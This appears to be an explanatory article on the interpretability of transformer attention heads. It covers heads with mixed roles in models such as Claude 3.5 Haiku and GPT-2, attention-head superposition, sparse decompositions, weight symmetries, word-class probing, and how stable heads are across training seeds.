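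The accounts of head 9.0 are compatible because attention shares describe which tokens the head attends to, while features describe its output. A head that gathers information about looking and seeing would probably attend to nouns like *eyes* and *glance*, and a count by part-of-speech tag would record this as a preference for nouns.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. The tokens that one head attends to most are mainly places, with some people and sports teams, so a tag count would probably label it a proper-noun head. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

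In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast* to an unrelated *a*, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at *a*, and this head was reading it. When Luger and colleagues replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the weight fell to 0.08. Counting part-of-speech tags would have recorded this as attention to a determiner, although the head was evidently comparing countries. They do not think this comparison explains everything the head does.

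### Testing several jobs directly

In 2023, another group of researchers examined head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers, trained on web text and computer code. They sorted about 5 million attention patterns from 5,000 texts and labelled a pattern only if one known behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attention to a few previous tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by null attention, but many patterns fitted no label.

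They tested three behaviours on prompts made to resemble code. For each prompt, they redirected the head's attention to the first token at the one position where the behaviour should matter:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first: intact | Correct token ranked first: redirected | Mean probability: intact | Mean probability: redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
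| Reading an earlier line break with similar indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Reading the previous few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions made little difference. The model used this head in all three situations. Two of the behaviours may be related, because the induction prompts also tested the head at a line break followed by indentation, but reading the previous tokens looks like a separate job.

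One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an even clearer case. Earlier work had described it as helping to measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens that make up a year, such as *1* and *776*, and the pieces of long words, such as *interpret* and *ability*. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is evidence that the behaviours differ inside the head and not only to a reader. Together, they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

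Identifying the head's jobs did not give a complete account of them. The head linked the two tokens of a year strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention maps nor the features had shown.

Another Haiku head shows how a narrow test can make a general job look like a specialised one. It picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such questions. In other texts, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single job, though they are not fully convinced.

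Heads in translation models can also help with more than one kind of relation between tokens. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies "general-purpose" heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that served different relations, in different translation directions.

### Attention-head superposition

A head can do several jobs that no other head does. In GPT-2 small, a head's output can vary along up to 64 independent directions, so later layers can distinguish its jobs by the direction of its output. Luger and colleagues point out that this does not work for a neuron in a feed-forward layer. The neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

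In attention-head superposition, a layer performs more functions than it has heads, and some functions exist only in the sum of several heads. Suppose that two heads, A and B, help to choose between three next words. Whenever A is active, it adds 2 to the score of *red* and 1.5 to that of *orange*. Whenever B is active, it adds 2 to *yellow* and 1.5 to *orange*:

| Active heads | *red* | *yellow* | *orange* | Highest score |
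|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | *red* |
| B only | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | *yellow* |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 3 | *orange* |

Two heads now produce three different predictions. Someone who inspected them separately would call A the red head and B the yellow head, and would not find an orange head. But when both are active the prediction is *orange*, and removing A changes it to *yellow*. A drawback of this arrangement is that *orange* gets 1.5 points even when only one of the heads is active.

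The information a head copies from a token depends only on that token's vector. If the right output depends on several earlier tokens together, a single head may not be able to produce it. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that this limitation leads a model to combine heads that read from different tokens, so that their outputs reinforce or cancel one another.

### Evidence from language models

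In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary evidence of superposition in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for one of its layers, built from 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. The researchers treated the result as moderate support for superposition.

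Functions may also span layers. An autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But the researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the reduction may come partly from two layers doing the same job.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced heads with much smaller units. Each unit collects a single number from the tokens it attends to and writes it along a single direction:

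$$u_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

This is the formula for an ordinary head, except that $v_j$ is one number instead of a vector. Each attention layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads. He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units to reproduce a layer's output, with only 64 active at each token.

They then traced each unit back to the original heads, counting the heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the rest from more than three. By this count, roughly half of the units span several heads, although the figure in the paper's main text is about 25%.

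A job shared by several heads can also be visible in each head, not only in their sum. In Pythia-160M, one unit performs induction for the word *you*, and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute to it almost equally. Both are induction heads in their own right, so each can be understood without the other. GPT-2's two induction heads in layer 5 share a job in the same way.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training favoured splits that needed only a few pieces for any given text. The model also had to behave normally without the unneeded pieces, even when an adversarial procedure chose which to remove and by how much.

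In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One piece was active at only some copula verbs (verbs like *is* that link a subject to a description). This piece and another together detected the word *it* followed by such a verb. This grammatical function is much narrower than recognising verbs, and no single head corresponds to it.

The evidence that jobs span heads is fairly strong, but the evidence for superposition in the strict sense is still indirect. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that it occurs but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head but clear when one views a few heads together. Such behaviour is difficult to identify because, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) explains, nobody knows the true list of functions in a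 model trained on natural language. An unreadable head might therefore have several jobs of its own or be part of a computation spread over many heads.

### What smaller units reveal

The units that He and colleagues trained often had narrower roles than the heads they replaced. In Pythia-160M, they found units for induction on last names, for years of birth and death, and for positions where the previous token is *can* or *could*. In one test, a language model explained the units about as well as it explained the features of sparse autoencoders.

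In Llama 3.1 8B, they traced how the units handle the sum *36 + 62*. Three units respond to the first number, and each is consistent with many possibilities:

- One responds to numbers from 27 to 43.
- One responds to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6.
- One responds to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 fits all three. Another three units identify 62 in the same way, as a number between 38 and 63, between 55 and 99, and ending in 2. A reader sees the number 36 as one item, but the information reaches the end of the prompt in several overlapping parts.

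These units show what attention moves, but less about why it goes to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting a head's attention scores. They first used sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. Since the score multiplies the vectors at two tokens, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

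$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m\sum_n a_{im}\,a_{jn}\,\bigl(f_m W_{QK} f_n^\top\bigr) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_{im}$ is the activity of feature $m$ at token $i$, and $f_m$ is the feature's direction. A large term means that a feature at the reading token and a feature at the attended token together draw the head's attention. The remainder contains constant terms and anything the features do not capture.

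### Word class as one term in a score

Word class can influence a head without defining its job. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est*, which asks for the opposite of *small*, and the model answered *grand*. A small set of heads carried the information, and their attention scores depended on "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and adjective features at *petit*. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict *petit* and words of similar meaning. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

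Being an adjective therefore made *petit* more likely to attract these heads' attention, but the heads' job was to turn a meaning into its opposite. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar step in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. In that model, a few heads move information about "large" to a later position and transform it into "small".

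A preference for names appeared in the same way. Given a text about *Aunt Mary Sue* that ended in *Aunt Mary*, Haiku completed it with *Sue*. In the relevant heads' scores, one term matched *Mary* with the token that had followed it earlier, another matched features for the names of aunts and uncles, and a third was a general bias towards names.

The researchers also found that many heads share this job. In a similar prompt about *Aunt Sally*, they had to change the inputs of 3% to 10% of the heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers had been compensating, which would be another case of self-repair.

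The same method revealed a job that spans quite different subjects. Some heads attend from a stated property to the thing it describes when the two match, as with *yellow* and a banana, and others do so when they do not, as with *red* and a banana. The same heads seem to check sums such as *18 + 5 = 23*. Both tasks could be described as comparing two pieces of information, though a survey by topic might list colours and arithmetic as separate jobs.

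### What the smaller units leave unexplained

None of these methods yet explains attention completely. Kamath and colleagues explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of every other token, and they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter. For a multiple-choice question, they showed that the heads attended to features marking an answer as correct, but they could not fully trace how the model had computed those features because part of the computation was in the remainder.

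He et al. restricted each unit's output to a single direction, but groups of 64 units in Pythia-160M still share one set of queries and keys. The units imitated the original layer much less accurately when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of an original head. Most of the trained units were inactive, and in one test the units left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained.

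Units that write along only one direction may also be too small. An induction head can copy thousands of different words, and Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for it in a two-layer model, each covering a single word. Luger and colleagues suggest that such a set may be better understood as one behaviour. The data may not settle how to count jobs. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the heads they used, the groups ranged smoothly from very small to very large, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad functions.

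Other methods start with the head and divide its matrices. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits a head's scores into terms along the main directions of its query and key matrices. In Pythia heads involved in completing a name, it generally took fewer terms to account for the attention at the end of training than at the start.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies another decomposition to the circuit that completes *Mary*. In the name mover heads, one component promoted a feature for predicting women's names and suppressed one for predicting men's names. That would help the model choose *Mary* over *John*, but not over *Anna*. The researchers found no component specific to *Mary*, although the original study of the circuit had shown that these heads copy particular names.

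## Why training does not assign each head one job

Training adjusts a transformer's weights so that the model predicts text better. Nothing in this objective requires each head to have a job that a person could name. Several proofs establish how freely a layer can divide work among its heads under this objective. Simplified models of training and measurements of trained models explain more, but the link between these causes and the mixed heads of real language models is still partly conjecture.

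### The loss depends only on the sum

The loss depends on a layer's heads only through the sum of their outputs. Training changes each head's weights to reduce the loss, whether or not the change makes the head's role simpler. If a head that mostly reads from nouns could also reduce the loss by copying line breaks, training would tend to add the second job. Training could also spread one job over several heads, as in superposition.

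The layers above receive only this sum, so they cannot make each head do a separate job either. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that no linear operation on the sum can recover one head's contribution without information about the other heads.

The heads of a layer also start out interchangeable, because their initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. No head is set up in advance to handle nouns. If two heads started with identical weights, training would adjust them identically and they would stay the same (leaving aside random methods such as dropout). Small random differences at the start therefore influence which head takes on which role. A layer of 12 heads could divide the same 12 roles among its heads in 479,001,600 equally good ways.

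### Equivalent weights inside one head

There is more freedom inside each head. The attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the change in the key matrix:

$$(W^Q M)\,(W^K M^{-\top})^\top = W^Q M M^{-1} (W^K)^\top = W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

For example, if $M$ doubles the first entry of every query, the compensating change halves the first entry of every key. The product of the two entries stays the same, so all the scores and attention weights do too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives a corresponding rule for the value and output matrices.

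For a head whose queries have 64 entries, $M$ has 4,096 entries, and almost any values for them give an equivalent head. A single entry of a query therefore has no fixed meaning. Even if entry 17 of the query were large only for nouns, an equivalent head could spread the same information over all 64 entries.

Most current models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key entries, which gives them less of this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that $M$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair, so it has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. The values and outputs keep their full freedom.

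### Each head has its own softmax

The division of a layer into heads is not arbitrary, because each head applies its own softmax before the layer sums the heads' outputs. If attention were only a chain of matrix multiplications, one could mix the entries of different heads freely, and "head 5" would be as arbitrary a label as "entry 17".

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in attention without rotary position embeddings, two sets of weights give the same output for every input only if their sole differences are the order of the heads and compensating changes within each head. The proof assumes that all the heads in a layer have different query-key products and that their matrices have full rank, which is almost always true.

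*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) illustrates the limit with two heads of four entries each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight entries, 39,168 mix entries between the heads, and none of these preserves the layer's function in general.

With well-chosen inputs, one can even recover the separate heads from their sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, use sequences with one unusual token and $m$ copies of another. If a head gives the unusual token $r$ times as much weight as each copy, the unusual token changes that head's output by:

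$$\frac{c\,r}{m + r}$$

Here $c$ is the difference between the values that the head reads from the two tokens. Suppose $c$ is 1 for both head A and head B, while $r$ is 1 for A and 9 for B. The heads contribute 0.5 and 0.9 with one copy, and 0.1 and 0.5 with nine copies. Each contribution shrinks at its own rate as the sequence gets longer, and Kim and Kim prove that enough measurements of the sum identify every head.

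This is consistent with the proof that later layers cannot separate the heads, because that proof concerns a single total, while Kim and Kim compare the totals for many inputs that they choose freely. They also assume exact outputs, and show that small errors in the outputs can make similar heads much harder to tell apart.

Heads with the same query-key product have the same attention weights on every text, so only the sum of their outputs matters. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one can split a head into two such heads without changing the model's output. For example, one could produce 30% of the original head's output and the other 70%. The loss would be the same either way, so minimising it would not favour the single head.

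Tran, Vo and colleagues summarise their result as "each individual head plays its own unique role". This is true in the sense that the other heads in the layer cannot exactly reproduce what a head does on every input. But a unique role need not be simple or correspond to a grammatical category.

The proofs also show that reordering heads and making compensating changes within them do not change any head's behaviour, so they cannot give a noun head a second job. Mixed roles must arise because quite different sets of heads can reach nearly the same loss, as in the two summarisation models that scored alike but had different word-class preferences. This evidence is empirical, whereas the theorems concern one layer's exact output on all inputs, including vectors that no text would produce. On real text, heads with different weights may still be close substitutes.

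### A word's class is mostly in its own vector

Heads move information between tokens, but most words' parts of speech can be identified without information from other tokens. *The*, for example, is a determiner wherever it occurs.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested BERT's vectors with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's vectors while the model itself stays fixed. Their probe received only the vectors of the word it had to label, so any information about neighbouring words had to be in those vectors already. It tagged 89% of the words correctly from BERT's starting vectors, before any attention layer had acted.

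Tenney and colleagues then gave the probe access to one more layer at a time and recorded how much its score improved. From these gains, they estimated the average layer at which the probe first gets a label right, leaving out the words it could already label from the starting vectors:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Here $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain from adding layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

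Part-of-speech information persists beyond the early layers. When a probe could draw on all 24 layers of BERT-large, it tended to rely most on layers 9 to 20 for many of the tasks tested. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT spread part-of-speech information over many layers, with different distinctions between tags in different layers.

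*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) predicted word class from a small set of sparse-autoencoder features in a language model. The macro F1 scores, which count every class equally, were 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81 out of 1 at three successive depths. Heads at almost any depth could therefore use word class, but Tenney and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not prove that the model uses it.

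If the vector at *dog* already marks it as a noun, a head that only found nouns would add little. Copying into the vector at *chased* only the fact that a noun came earlier would not be very informative, since most sentences contain a noun. Copying which noun it was, or whether it was plural, is more useful, but requires the head to attend to the right noun.

Word class can help with this choice but does not settle it. Suppose a left-to-right model reads *The dog by the gate chased a cat*, and a head at *chased* adds 2 to the score of every noun and scores the other words 0. *Dog* and *gate* each receive a weight of 0.39. If the head also adds 3 to the score of the subject, *dog* receives 0.93 and *gate* 0.05. BERT's direct-object head and the heads that Kamath and colleagues traced from *petit* to *grand* seem to use word class this way, as one part of a match.

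This plausibly explains why few heads track only word class, but it is still a conjecture. The probing studies did not vary the amount of word-class information in the starting vectors to see whether the heads would develop differently.

### Words whose class depends on context

The argument is weakest for words like *bat*, which is a noun in *they dropped the bat* and a verb in *they bat first*. The starting vector for *bat* does not distinguish the two uses, so attention has to bring in some context.

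The model does not need a noun head or a verb head to tell whether *bat* is a noun or a verb. A previous-token head at *bat* would read *the* in *the bat* and *they* in *they bat*, and a feed-forward layer could usually work out the part of speech of *bat* from that. The head would help to identify a noun by reading a determiner, and a verb by reading a pronoun. Counting the part-of-speech tags of the words it reads would not reveal this role.

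*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) tracked one feature of a transformer's vectors in sentences where *left* is a verb and in sentences where it is another part of speech. The difference in the feature's activity between the two groups grew over the early layers. In layer 2, most of the feature's strongest examples used *left* in the sense of leaving, and in layer 4 all of them did.

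The model takes more layers to determine the part of speech of some words. In *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, the probes of Tenney and colleagues first labelled *today* a common noun. In later layers, they labelled it a proper noun, part of the name of the television network China Today. Classifying *today* here depends on working out what the sentence is about, so the model does not always determine part of speech before doing other processing.

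Studies of newer models have also tracked ambiguous words, but they compared meanings rather than word classes (a *river bank* and a *savings bank* are both nouns). *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) found that the vectors for the two meanings were nearly identical at first and began to separate 20% to 25% of the way through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) found the largest differences in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. If word classes separate in a similar way, the earliest heads must treat the noun *bat* and the verb *bat* almost alike, while later heads can distinguish them.

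### A simplified model of how heads separate

The way heads learn may also produce mixed roles. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a training setup simple enough for mathematical proofs. Each input is a sequence of tokens made of random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal combines a few hidden directions in proportions that vary between sequences.

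The model has a single attention layer, and each head $h$ has one vector $k_h$ with which it scores the tokens. The output is the average over the $H$ heads:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_{h\ell}\,x_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{k_h\cdot x_\ell}}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e^{k_h\cdot x_m}}$$

At first, all the heads learn the same average signal, and they start to differ only later. In a simulation with two heads and tokens of 10,000 numbers each, the heads began to learn the average signal at a training time of about 1 and began to differ at about 10.

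The delay occurs because heads that are exactly alike receive the same adjustments. Only their tiny random differences can grow. For tokens of $D$ numbers, the heads' initial alignment with the hidden directions is around $1/\sqrt{D}$, and it takes a time proportional to $\log D$ to become noticeable. The claims about this process have different degrees of support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| All heads first learn the average signal, if it is not zero | Proved for very large $D$ |
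| Heads separate after a time proportional to $\log D$ | Proved for a weak average signal and small starting weights; simulations suggest that it holds more widely |
| The separation becomes a sharp transition as $D$ grows | Conjectured, with support from simulations |
| Heads learn the directions in which the signal varies most first | Proved for the start of the separation; heuristic arguments and simulations for the rest |
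| Each softmax head learns a mixture of directions | Simulations |

The last claim is the most relevant to whether each head has one job. With two directions and four heads, each head takes one of the four combinations of positive and negative signs. As an analogy, suppose one direction separated nouns from verbs and the other separated singular from plural. One head would then handle singular nouns, another plural nouns, and the other two verbs, but no head would handle nouns in general.

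The mixing depends on the softmax. Sagitova and colleagues also tested a version that normalises the attention weights across all heads together, so a head with high scores can reduce the influence of the others. In this version, the heads tended to learn single directions. Similarly, in a test with images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads each blended several digits, while the alternative produced heads with clearly distinct ones.

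An ordinary softmax head cannot give every token zero weight, so in this model it adds noise to the average when the direction it detects is absent. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax attention cannot reach zero error on the task if signals and their opposites both occur regularly.

Real transformers have other ways to limit such noise, including null attention. A head's value and output matrices can also filter what it writes. The simplified model has no such matrices, no feed-forward layers and no residual stream, and its tokens are not words. Sagitova and colleagues note that in earlier solvable models, which learn linear regression from examples in their input, different heads focused on different tasks or single directions. The staged separation appears in both those models and the simplified one, but the mixtures may be particular to the simplified one.

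### Heads followed through training

Real heads also start out alike and then diverge. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the 16 heads of a small language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, captures how precisely training has to set a head's weights:

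$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

$V(t)$ is the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$, with the rest of the model fixed. If halving $t$ leaves an eighth of the volume, $\lambda$ is 3. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ by randomly disturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rose. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

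The heads' curves were similar early in training, then separated into groups that matched what the heads did at the end. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, two were induction heads, and the other 11 mostly predicted common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have a higher coefficient.

To find out what each head did, the researchers mean-ablated it and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program then sorted these by pattern. For one head in the second layer, 98% of the cases involved brackets, quotation marks and similar pairs, making it almost purely a bracket-matching head. Training can therefore produce a head with nearly one job, though this head's job was an operation rather than a word class.

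Another head in the same layer was much more mixed. Paired expressions such as *neither … nor* accounted for 43.2% of its cases, and looser patterns, such as the full stops in *N.A.S.A.*, for 32.6%. It got its label from the larger group. The exact shares depend on the program, which assigned each case to the first pattern that fitted. Still, a manual check also found several kinds of pattern in this head.

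Roles also moved between heads during training, as they later can during pruning. After 8,500 steps, a head in the first layer helped predict *ago* in phrases such as *years ago*. By step 50,000, a head in the second layer had taken over this role, and the first-layer head predicted *ago* only as part of a word, as in *Santiago*. The two previous-token heads also began by predicting common sequences. A head's final role can therefore depend on what other heads have learned.

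Wang and colleagues suggest that patterns in the training data drive these changes. For example, one of the two induction heads became more important for computer code than the other. But they only observed ordinary training and did not change the data to test this explanation.

### The same design with a different seed

If training assigned each head a fixed job, training the same design again should produce matching heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* with 26 designs of GPT-like models. They trained 24 of the designs from 50 seeds each and the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small, from five seeds each, making 1,210 models in total.

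They compared each head with all the heads in the same layer of another model, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights on 100 prompts. They kept the best match in each of the other models and averaged the results:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\,\max_j\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\cos\bigl(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of models with the same design, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $A_i(p)$ is the attention weights of head $i$ on prompt $p$, and $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is the attention weights of head $j$ in model $n$ on the same prompt. Because the score uses the best match, numbering the heads differently does not lower it.

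In one design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Other deep designs also had their least stable heads around the middle. Allowing matches between layers raised the stability scores only slightly, so most of the instability did not come from heads moving to another layer. The middle heads also differed most from others in their own layer, so fewer similar heads could serve as a match.

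A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Heads that do different things can also score high. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token as null attention and the remaining 0.1 on different words, their cosine similarity is 0.99. The score compares only attention patterns, so it may also miss a function that two heads carry out with different patterns. Bali and colleagues did not measure word-class preferences, and we cannot tell from a low score alone whether a noun-leaning head has disappeared.

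Stability also depended on training. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all designs without feed-forward layers, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The two GPT-2 small versions also used different learning rates (0.00005 without weight decay and 0.0001 with it), so weight decay may not explain all of the improvement there. The other designs used the same learning rate for both versions.

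Bali and colleagues link this effect to the size of the weights, because layers with larger query matrices tended to have less stable heads. This is only a correlation. The size of the query matrix does not determine a head's behaviour by itself, because in these models doubling every query and halving every key would leave the attention weights unchanged.

When the researchers switched off heads one at a time, the less stable heads in deeper layers tended to matter more for prediction, though the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

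The residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. The comparison is inexact because Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with a different score (centred kernel alignment), which treats two sets of vectors as the same if one is a rotation of the other. Still, one would expect this difference if training constrains the heads' combined output more tightly than how they divide the work. The largest models in the study had 124 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the heads of today's much larger models vary as much across seeds.
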